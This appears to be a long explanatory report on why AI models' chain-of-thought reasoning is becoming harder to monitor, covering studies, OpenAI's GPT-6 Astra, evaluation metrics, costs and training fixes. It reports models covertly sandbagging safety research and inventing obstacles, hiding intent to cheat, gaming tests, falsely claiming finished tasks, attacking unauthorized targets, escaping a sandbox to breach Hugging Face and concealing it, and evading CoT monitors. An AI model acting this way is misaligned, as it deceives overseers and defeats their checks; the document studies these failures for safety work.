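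The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't identified the information it says the researchers mishandled, and the use of disappearing messages could reflect either a leak or ordinary caution. Before the firings, Korbak wrote in a public post, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. This suggests the company had tolerated at least some open criticism. But both accounts may be partly right. To check whether Astra's design makes it harder to monitor, outside researchers would need architectural details that OpenAI treats as some of its most valuable secrets. The company could regard sharing them as a serious breach even if the employee's motive was safety.

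### What OpenAI has said since

In the system card, OpenAI was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not specifically account for Astra's greater controllability. It said less about whether those changes had helped Astra reason without text. Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on CoT monitoring was "progressively diminishing".

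On 10 November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), with Pachocki and Korbak among its authors. The paper found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a CoT. The study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Inc. Russia, but its summary doesn't say which changes had this effect. The finding is compatible with the earlier statement, which concerned control over the text, but it makes Astra's reported loops harder to dismiss as irrelevant to monitoring.

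OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) a week later. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitors in some tests, according to excerpts and commentary in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Monitors with access to both its reasoning and actions could still catch certain attempts at sabotage or escape. The newer model also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in those tests less reassuring.

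In September, OpenAI promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. It gave no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't use that promise to judge whether GPT-6.2 Astra came close to it. The Free Press Journal reports in *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) that on 30 November the company proposed requiring developers to show that a model can still be monitored before it passes the first of a series of capability thresholds.

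Much less is public about other frontier laboratories. ByteDance researchers worked on *SMELT*, but the paper doesn't establish what the company uses in its main products. A reader commenting on the essay about Astra recalled speculation from the spring that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a looped transformer, and asked whether anyone had confirmed or refuted it. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR staff access similar to its own employees', but the Journal reports that the agreement excludes information about model architectures.

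## Why is written reasoning becoming less informative?

A model can keep writing a CoT for every task while the text reveals less and less. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI, Korbak (2025) said monitoring is possible because transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks and because models struggle to keep information out of the text even when told to. Within a year, both had become less true of OpenAI's models, even though the models had not switched to neuralese.

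The most direct evidence on the causes comes from the study OpenAI published in November 2026. Its researchers examined how pretraining, architecture, RL and training data generated by AI models affect no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a CoT, while RL and model-generated data could increase controllability. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as developers make them more intelligent.

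They also cautioned that both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that could do a task silently may still write out its reasoning, and according to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their text were no better at evading monitors in some of the tests. Conversely, a model could score low on both measures but write in a private jargon, or write too little to reveal much.

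### Doing more without writing

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff), a study from Redwood Research and its partners, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, the use of software tools and safety-related topics such as scheming. Prompts and limits on the output format kept the models from writing reasoning before they answered.

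To judge how hard each question was, the researchers estimated how long a person would need with a calculator, pencil and paper but no AI. Some of these times came from existing data and some from small trials. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest, using human times as examples. The researchers then fitted a logistic curve for each model, which has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(b × (ln t − ln h)))

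Here t is the time a person takes to answer a question, b sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as that time increases, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which it has a 50% success rate.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. The horizon has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 167 to 691 days. The researchers also measured difficulty without relying on human times, by counting the fewest tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve a question in eight attempts. Without any text, GPT-5.5 could answer half the questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens of reasoning. The token count at which models succeed half the time has doubled every 437 days.

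Abilities that use written reasoning have grown faster than those that don't. METR found that time horizons for software tasks with a CoT doubled every 182 days. The two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from reasoning in text. A growing share of what models can do therefore depends on written reasoning. But monitoring depends on how much a model can do silently in absolute terms. A model that needs a CoT for a week-long project could still make a harmful decision silently if that decision takes only three minutes of thought.

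Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or judge whether a situation looks like a test, but they doubt it is enough to plan a long-term bid for power. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, which would allow much more subversion. Even at the slow end of the interval, it would reach almost 10 minutes by 2030.

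Some of the questions test memory rather than reasoning, so the horizon doesn't measure only silent reasoning. It may also be too low, because reasoning models don't usually answer immediately and might do better with more help. The test also doesn't count reasoning that a model might encode in innocent-looking text. The researchers measured what models could do without written reasoning and don't claim that current models are hiding anything.

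Much of this growth seems to come from pretraining. Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

N is the number of tokens in the text, and P is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If it learns to give them 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4. Lower perplexity is better, and pretraining directly minimizes its logarithm.

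In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the LessWrong user draganover (2026) collected evidence that a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) with lower perplexity reliably leads to a finished model that can do more without a CoT. A plausible reason is that human writing is full of conclusions whose steps the writer left out. If a training text says that a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20, bought 6 more and ended up with 9, the model has to predict the "9" without writing any working, so it can improve its prediction by learning to do both calculations in a single pass.

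This link is a correlation, and models with lower perplexity usually differ in other ways, such as size. That may not matter much in practice, because a developer who improves a base model by any of the usual means should expect it to reason better without CoT too. Better pretraining and new architectures are also hard to separate. For example, the looped models in *SMELT* had lower perplexity than ordinary ones. draganover adds that architectural changes such as Astra's reported loops can raise no-CoT ability further.

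A decision that takes little reasoning may never appear in the text, even if nobody has told the model to hide it. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a possible example in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's researchers noticed Astra doing worse on some tasks related to AI safety. In most of the sessions where this happened, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform. One of the researchers said they had no evidence that the behaviour was strategic.

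### Better control over the text

In March 2026, OpenAI and researchers at three universities published a study suggesting that models had very little control over their CoT. They gave 13 models thousands of questions with instructions like those OpenAI later used to test Astra. For example, models had to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their CoT.

Most models followed instructions about their chain of thought (CoT) less than 10% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. They followed instructions about their final answers much more often, 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest score for controlling its CoT, 0.1%. The Decoder reports a high of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives a high of about 15.4%. In one case, GPT-5.2 was told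 to avoid the word "XOR" but used it several times, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times.

RL training seemed to make monitoring easier. It cut controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its written reasoning, by more than a factor of ten, plausibly because it rewarded only correct answers and models gained nothing by following those instructions. Controllability also fell when questions were harder or the reasoning was longer, and it was higher in larger open models. Telling a model about a monitor raised its controllability score by at most four percentage points.

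Astra reversed this trend six months later, following such instructions in most of its CoTs of moderate length. Korbak spent several weeks looking for the cause. He wrote in a post, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra is hard to monitor*, that controllability had risen during RL, unlike in earlier models. The November study also found that RL can increase controllability. The fall measured in March therefore came from how developers were using RL on those models, and a different mix of tasks or rewards can raise controllability instead.

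Korbak also found that controllability was strongly correlated with no-CoT capability across several generations of models. This makes sense because a model that can reach an answer without writing out its reasoning can write about something else. When Astra described a wooden desk while correctly answering a history question, it must have worked out the answer in its activations. The two proxies in the November study therefore overlap, and a rise in both may partly reflect the same change.

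Written reasoning may also be becoming less informative because models have learned to think about how people evaluate them. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as their RL progressed, a behaviour it calls "metagaming". A model that often considers who is checking its work may be better able to adjust what the checker sees, though it won't necessarily do so.

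Avoiding a word is also very different from building a false justification. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, which discusses the March study, worried less about models controlling their vocabulary than about a model steering its reasoning to excuse a particular action. According to Mowshowitz, Astra revealed less about its cheating when asked to be less monitorable, but could not reveal more when asked to be more monitorable. If so, developers can't get Astra to show more of its reasoning just by asking.

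### Training that reaches the text

Developers can also make a CoT less informative by rewarding the model for how its CoT reads. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the CoT of a stronger model doing programming tasks for signs that it was exploiting flaws in the tests instead of solving the problems. Reading the CoT could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs. But when the researchers penalized the model for revealing an intent to cheat in its CoT, it eventually learned to hide that intent and kept cheating.

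A simplified version of the reward makes the reason clear. Suppose a model gets 1 point for passing the tests and loses 1 point if the monitor objects to its CoT. If an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time:

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 |

Penalising cheating that is visible in the chain of thought makes open cheating the least rewarded option, but cheating without mentioning it still earns more reward than honest work, so RL will favour this as soon as the model happens to try it.

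Those models are long out of date, but the result supports a rule OpenAI still tries to follow, which is to reward the outcome of the reasoning without rewarding or penalizing the text. According to Pachocki in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI designed o1-preview, its first reasoning model, to hide its CoT from users so that the company would not face pressure to make it presentable. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training on the text.

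This rule has become harder to follow. When o1-preview solved a mathematics problem, its reasoning was clearly separate from its answer. A newer model might write to a customer, hand part of the job to another AI and run a program, reasoning between steps. Pachocki says developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which makes the boundary between supervised and unsupervised text less clear. For example, training might teach a model to leave "I haven't checked this" out of its messages to customers. The model could then write it less often in its private reasoning too, even though nobody graded that reasoning.

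Rewards that don't match what the developer wants may also make written reasoning less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) links such rewards to a loss of monitorability.

Developers have also accidentally exposed the CoT to the training signal. Anthropic did so in around 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It was at least the company's second such incident. OpenAI has also accidentally graded CoTs during RL, but it investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a Redwood researcher judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would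 otherwise have caused.

It is unclear how much such accidents have changed the reasoning text. In the discussion of the March study, someone who appears to have worked on it guessed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had so much control over its CoT because Anthropic had put that CoT under training pressure. Mowshowitz suggests a similar explanation for why Claude models had more control than OpenAI's models until Astra caught up. To test these guesses, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models and expose the CoT of only one to training pressure.

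### Stranger and shorter text

If developers leave the CoT alone, though, it can drift from plain English. OpenAI's o3 sometimes filled its CoT with words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" where they made no obvious sense.

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes similar oddities produced on purpose. The researchers used RL to train small models on math problems after the models had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. They varied the temperature, which controls how often a model picks an unlikely token, and the number of tokens the model could use. They also tried rewarding or penalizing models for moving away from their original word choices. Several combinations, especially those with high temperatures, produced models that were very accurate but wrote nonsensical tokens in their reasoning.

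Strange tokens can become more common in a model's reasoning even if they do nothing useful. At a high temperature, many attempts contain an odd word by chance. If one of these attempts succeeds, RL makes every token in it more likely, including the odd word. A reader may then struggle to tell whether the word is harmless clutter or has acquired a meaning for the model.

Researchers disagree about how common this drift is. In the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, one person accepted that the strange passages were real but thought people were sharing the worst examples. Others cite the clear English of Anthropic's models as evidence that drift isn't the default. A commenter objected that Anthropic's CoTs had clearly been under significant training pressure, so they couldn't show how a model reasons without it. If that is right, a tidy CoT may be less informative than a slightly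 odd one. Astra's drift seems limited so far, since AISI could generally understand its raw reasoning.

Astra's brevity is a bigger problem. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that longer CoTs are generally easier to monitor. But every token costs money and time, so developers have reason to reward short answers. A simple version of such a reward is:

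reward = (1 if correct, 0 if not) − c × number of tokens

If the length penalty c is 0.0001 per token, cutting 1,000 tokens increases the reward as much as raising the success rate by 10 percentage points. The easiest words to cut are those the answer doesn't depend on. A model that exploits a flaw in a test may have to write out how the exploit works, but it doesn't have to write "Let's hack" first. A length penalty could therefore remove the remarks that have been most useful to monitors long before it removes any necessary reasoning.

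According to Inc. Russia, the November study's researchers attributed part of the loss of transparency to efforts to save computing power. It is less clear how far this applies to Astra, whose brevity may come from greater capability. But compression alone can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) used it as one of three ways to make test models less monitorable, then showed that further training could improve monitorability again.

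### Is greater intelligence enough to explain the drop?

When OpenAI released Astra, Korbak attributed its lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to direct pressure on the CoT or a change of architecture. Besides the blurred line around supervised text, Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* cites models' growing ability to reason about and manipulate their own reasoning, and better pretraining, which has made models much smarter even without written reasoning.

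Mowshowitz agrees that greater capability explains much of the drop, but thinks the drop is too large for capability to explain all of it. He calls the unexplained part "dark matter". Given Astra's general ability, he would have expected its no-CoT horizon in AISI's mathematics test to be between five and nine minutes, but AISI estimated 30.9 minutes.

This jump also looks too large for the trend that Ward and colleagues found. Going from Sol's 3.6 minutes to Astra's 30.9 requires about 3.1 doublings, which would take more than three years at 373 days each. Even at the fast end of their interval, 167 days, it would take about 17 months, but Astra came out only months after Sol. The comparison is rough, because AISI used only competition mathematics, and possible contamination makes its estimate for Astra uncertain. If Astra's true horizon were nine minutes, most of the gap between the jump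 and the trend would disappear.

RL went from reducing controllability to increasing it. This change is stronger evidence for Mowshowitz's view because it doesn't depend on AISI's estimate, and a steady rise in intelligence wouldn't by itself explain it. OpenAI probably changed something about the training, though models may instead have crossed a threshold of ability beyond which the same training has a different effect.

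Mowshowitz also notes that monitorability fell mostly in tests of destructive actions, in the sabotage benchmark SHADE-Arena and in health questions, where a model's reasoning might count against it. He accepts that greater capability could still be the underlying cause. Other possible causes he lists include the loops, accidental pressure on the CoT, and pretraining data that now contains many descriptions of AI companies reading their models' reasoning. A model could learn from such data that someone is probably reading its reasoning.

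The November study supports parts of both accounts. It confirms that better pretraining increases silent reasoning, as Pachocki wrote. But it also finds that architecture, RL and model-generated data matter, so the drop isn't simply a side effect of intelligence. Pachocki's explanation is closer to this finding than Korbak's, since what a developer chooses to supervise is part of the training. The effects of these choices are still hard to separate from the effect of greater capability, because developers use better architectures, more RL and model-generated data to make their models more capable.

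The cause affects what developers can do. Mowshowitz hopes OpenAI is wrong that intelligence is the cause. If OpenAI is right, he expects CoT monitoring to last less than another year unless someone finds a way to improve it. If training choices are responsible, developers can change them, for example by not basing rewards on the CoT or by penalizing length less heavily. Pachocki doesn't consider the problems insurmountable, and hopes that a better understanding of how different training objectives interact will help.

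OpenAI said in Astra's system card that it was investigating whether it could reverse the increase in controllability in future models. It hadn't clearly done so by November, when GPT-6.2 Astra evaded CoT monitors better than its predecessor in some tests. Even if OpenAI succeeds, better pretraining will keep increasing what models can do without writing out their reasoning, and no developer wants a base model that is worse at predicting text.

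## What does a developer gain by keeping reasoning readable, and what does it pay?

Even if no regulator or customer asks for readable reasoning, it can help a developer's staff find cheating during training, work out why an agent went wrong, justify a release and reconstruct an incident. But a CoT long enough to be useful takes time and money to generate, and in at least one test it made a monitor perform worse.

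### Catching cheating and debugging agents

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing a test, whether or not it solved the problem the test was meant to check. If the model passes by exploiting a loophole, training teaches it to cheat. Checking the work directly is slow. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) notes that people can't practically review 10,000 lines of complex code, but a second model can search the chain of thought for signs of cheating.

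*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) describes two chains of thought from a coding task that nobody can complete honestly. In one, the model considered interfering with how the test measured time, and called this "arguably cheating". In the other, it didn't mention cheating, but it got past the tests and told the user it had made the requested fix. A developer can learn from the first chain of thought which part of the test needs repair, but with only the second would have to work that out from the code.

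*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by April 2026 OpenAI was already using CoT monitoring to look for such behaviour in its frontier models and internal agents. In September the company published training guidelines that recommend cleaning up flawed tasks and penalizing models that exploit them. The guidelines also recommend hiding the CoT from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Staff can then use the CoT to find a broken task without giving the model a reason to hide its cheating.

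Readable reasoning can also help developers narrow down why an agent misbehaved. AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks that authorized it to attack only certain targets. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unauthorized attack on outside software suppliers, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Astra often acknowledged the limits in its reasoning before exceeding them, so in those runs it hadn't simply overlooked the instruction. A record of its actions alone would not have shown this. When AISI stated that anything not on the list of targets was off limits, the behaviour became much less common.

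Debugging is harder when the CoT contains no explanation, as happened when Astra underperformed on safety research. OpenAI's researchers saw it add unnecessary preliminary steps, abandon solutions that worked and report obstacles that didn't exist. To test whether the type of research mattered, they gave Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on AI capabilities. Mowshowitz reports that it met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the safety versions and 16% on the others, and that telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. The experiment confirmed the problem, but the researchers still had to guess at the cause.

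### Justifying a release

OpenAI has begun to require safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. OpenAI measures monitorability during training and before deployment. Readable reasoning gives reviewers one more source of evidence about what the model has been doing. Without it, the developer may have to restrict the model more tightly, test it for longer or postpone the release.

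This benefit is hard to quantify. OpenAI treats monitoring as one of several layers of protection, and relies on it most during training, when it knows least about how the model will behave. It also calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they don't yet work like the formal approvals used in aviation. But OpenAI says its new requirements have slowed its releases, and delays are expensive, so evidence that shortened a review by even a week could be worth a lot.

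Monitoring also has a political use. CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety* describes monitoring as a key part of how OpenAI reassures regulators, lawmakers and the public that it can prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face breach

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated alongside OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood's work, wrote that lacking the chains of thought would have greatly hampered the investigation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

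Readable reasoning is most useful for understanding an agent's motive. In its August 2026 report, METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not at stealing the answer keys. A list of commands alone could fit either explanation. The difference matters to a developer because locking away the answer keys would do little to stop agents trying to learn how they would be scored.

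The agents had also tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI now recommends storing transcripts where nobody can edit them, which would protect both the reasoning and the record of actions.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. The system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI knew about the incident when it built the system. The replay also doesn't isolate the value of the CoT, because the system first looks for warning signs in the model's activations, and other models then read the reasoning and the actions together.

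A smaller incident in September illustrates the financial stakes. A model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI still stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Longer chains of thought may be cheap compared with such a pause, if they help the developer prevent incidents or resolve them sooner.

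Readable reasoning traces can't help if the model doesn't write any. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, some successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning text, even at the highest reasoning settings. Anyone investigating a real attack of that kind would have only the model's actions to examine.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, was an attempt to find out how much monitors can learn from a model's reasoning. It contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments, divided into three types:

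| Type | What the researchers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something in the prompt and ask a monitor whether it influenced the model | Adding a patient's own diagnosis to a health question |
| Process | Choose problems with only a few routes to the answer and ask whether the monitor can see the model taking one | A physics question with three known solutions, all using special relativity |
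| Outcome-property | Choose tasks whose results reveal what the model did, and ask the monitor to detect it | An impossible coding task that a model can pass only by cheating |

Interventions are the hardest of these to score. Suppose a model picks answer D 25% of the time on its own and 85% of the time when a hint points to D. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the D answers, but nobody can tell which ones. Guan and colleagues therefore give the monitor a full detection score if it flags at least 71% of them. This standard is lenient, because if the model followed the hint 80% of the time and otherwise answered as it would on its own, the hint would have caused 94% of the D answers.

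The overall score is g-mean², which OpenAI later used for Astra. It multiplies the share of real cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Guan and colleagues chose this measure over the more common F1 score because models misbehave at different rates. F1 combines the share of real cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Imagine a monitor that is right about 99% of cheating attempts and 99% of honest ones:

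| Out of 10,000 attempts | Cheats caught | False alarms | F1 | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 are cheating | 4,950 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 100 are cheating | 99 | 99 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

The monitor is equally good in both cases, so F1 would make the more honest model look harder to monitor. But g-mean² doesn't show that half the alarms in the second case are false, which a developer needs to know because someone has to investigate them all.

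In the main results, monitors that saw only the CoT did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer CoTs were usually easier to monitor. The weakest results included tests of whether the model agreed with users to please them and whether it claimed to have finished a task after its tools failed. Making that false claim takes little reasoning, so the model doesn't need to write about it in the CoT.

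The models in this study included o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, and OpenAI has since released several generations of successors. The study's finding that RL did not materially reduce monitorability came from only two training runs, and because of Astra, it is now a poor guide to current models.

One evaluation, which tested whether a monitor could catch deliberate wrong answers, had shown a sharp drop in monitorability late in an RL run. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues explained that the model had mostly stopped giving deliberate wrong answers by that stage of the run, so the monitor's score fell because it found no motive behind ordinary mistakes. To correct the measurement, they now use 60% of the samples for each question to check whether the intervention had a real effect, and score the monitor on the remaining 40%. This check excludes the late results as unreliable. A developer that acted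 on the original score might have spent money fixing a problem it didn't have.

### The monitorability tax

A developer can often make a model easier to monitor by having it reason for longer, but the model then costs more to run. The developer can also switch to a smaller model. OpenAI trained a family of models on the same RL tasks after varying their pretraining compute about a hundredfold, and found that a small model reasoning at length could match a larger one reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation per token, so more of its reasoning can stay in the activations instead of appearing in the text.

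OpenAI calls the extra cost of the more readable option a monitorability tax. The prices in this example are invented:

| | Large model, brief reasoning | Small model, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Cost per task | $0.020 | $0.024 |
| Time at 100 tokens a second | 20 seconds | 2 minutes |

If both models do the task equally well, the tax is 0.024 ÷ 0.020 − 1 = 20%. At a million tasks a day, the developer would pay an extra $4,000 a day. The tax depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens. Here the small model costs a fifth as much per token but writes six times as many. If it wrote only four times as many, it would be 20% cheaper than the large model, and the developer would get readable reasoning and save money.

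The delay could matter more than the money. Small models usually generate text faster, but this one would have to be six times as fast to finish at the same time. An agent that takes hundreds of steps in sequence would lose time at each step. OpenAI left delay out of its comparison, though it acknowledged that delay may affect what developers choose.

A developer that switches to the small model may also give up some quality. OpenAI's results suggest that spending the additional 0.4 cents on another 400 tokens of reasoning from the large model instead would give slightly better answers but leave the reasoning much harder to monitor. The company wrote that it might become necessary to accept the lower quality as models improve and do riskier work.

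OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. It also tested them on mathematics, science and programming tasks similar to those they had trained on, so the small models might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. A smaller model can replace the large one only when the large one isn't reasoning as hard as it can. If a customer needs the best available model at its highest setting, there may be no smaller model that can do the job.

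The tax doesn't include the compute that monitors use. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring system added 20% to the inference compute being monitored, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This matches the 20% in the invented example only by coincidence. OpenAI would need some of this compute even if its models wrote out no reasoning, because the system checks activations as each token appears.

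A developer that rules out less readable architectures also gives up any savings they offer. Looping saved training compute in *SMELT*, for example, though two loops don't make a model unreadable.

Follow-up questions may give a monitor more text to read with less compute. In another experiment, OpenAI asked models a question after they had answered, such as whether they had made meaningful use of a hint, and showed the monitor the reasoning they wrote in response. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had originally reasoned only briefly. The follow-up CoT helped more than the follow-up answer. A developer could ask such questions only about suspicious cases, so most tasks would need no extra compute. OpenAI described the results as preliminary and tried only a few kinds of question.

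### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Developers may also be able to train for monitorability directly. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can predict a model's output from its CoT only if the CoT contains information about that output. Even then, the monitor might fail to extract the information.

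In October 2026, Bakker and Anwar used this idea in a separate stage of training at the end. The model answers the same question several times, and training rewards each CoT for how specifically it points to the output that followed it:

reward = (1 / output length) × [ln P(output | question, its own CoT) − ln(average P(output | question, each CoT))]

Suppose the model makes four attempts, and one ends in the answer C. If C has a probability of 0.9 after that attempt's CoT and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.3 and the reward is ln(0.9 / 0.3) ≈ 1.1. If C has a probability of 0.9 after all four, the CoT made no difference to the answer and the reward is ln 1 = 0, however well the CoT reads.

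The method has two safeguards. The researchers cap the reward for the most informative CoTs, so that training focuses on the least informative ones. They also penalize the model for changing which outputs follow a given CoT. Without this penalty, the model could raise its reward by inventing a code that predicts its outputs perfectly but that readers can't understand. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy or evade a particular one.

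To test the method, the researchers first made the reasoning of several models harder to monitor. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to write shorter chains of thought, which lowered its average monitorability rating on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The method then recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings. Performance held steady or improved on the mathematics questions and on a broader test of knowledge and reasoning.

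The effects were larger in models that had learned to conceal misbehaviour:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programming model: solutions that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programming model: correct solutions | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Programming model: cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer-service model: denials of a known product defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer-service model: false denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

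The programming model's improvement came mostly from chains of thought that already led to honest solutions, and less from ones that disclosed cheating. Its performance rose so much partly because it had been cheating most of the time, so a developer shouldn't expect a similar gain from an ordinary model. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

The training lengthened the CoTs of models whose reasoning had not been deliberately damaged. GPT-OSS-120B's average CoT on the science questions grew from 71 sentences to between 81 and 115, depending on how much the researchers let the model change. On questions about ethical judgement, a smaller model's CoTs became about twice as long. Bakker and Anwar leave open whether the gains are compatible with concise reasoning, whether they would survive further training, and whether they would extend to stronger agents with undamaged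 reasoning.

Other research also suggests that monitorability and performance don't always conflict. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested three training methods, including one that rewards a model according to a monitor's verdicts. All three could raise measured monitorability, though by different amounts, and the paper's two scoring methods sometimes gave conflicting results on individual tasks. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two changes to training that improved both monitorability and task performance over the usual method. By contrast, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that ordinary RL could make models easier to monitor even when that wasn't the goal, but that training with longer contexts could reduce this benefit while improving performance. How much performance a developer gives up for monitorability therefore depends partly on how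 it trains its models, and better methods might reduce the loss.

### When the reasoning misleads a monitor

All of these benefits assume that a monitor does better with the CoT than without it. AISI found a case in which the monitor did much worse with it. GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records from a security simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full CoT, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

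OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses that the monitor accepted. This would fit the earlier experiment in which a jury of OpenAI models failed to recognize most of another model's incorrect security analyses. AISI pointed to a different risk, that models from the same family may share blind spots. It could not easily test this with other companies' models because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

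The result conflicts with most of the evidence from *Monitoring Monitorability*, where monitors that saw everything usually did best. It also conflicts with OpenAI's sabotage tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which monitors that saw both reasoning and actions caught almost everything. A single comparison of unknown size doesn't outweigh those results, but it shows that adding the CoT can make a monitor perform worse.

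A developer could guard against this by running the monitor twice, once with the CoT and once without, and investigating if either run raises an alarm. On AISI's records, this would have missed at most 19% of the violations, since the run without the CoT would still have caught the rest. The developer would pay for two reviews and probably get more false alarms. It would also have to keep checking whether reading the CoT reveals anything new, because otherwise the extra run isn't worth the expense.

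### Whether customers reward it

Most customers of the leading developers never see the raw CoT. Guan and colleagues had to leave Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and Anthropic's Claude 4 models out of their comparison because these provided only summaries of their reasoning. OpenAI also hides its models' raw reasoning. In 2025 it argued that unrestricted reasoning might be unfit to show users because it could break the company's content rules, and suggested having a separate model summarize it. Customers therefore can't judge how informative the reasoning is.

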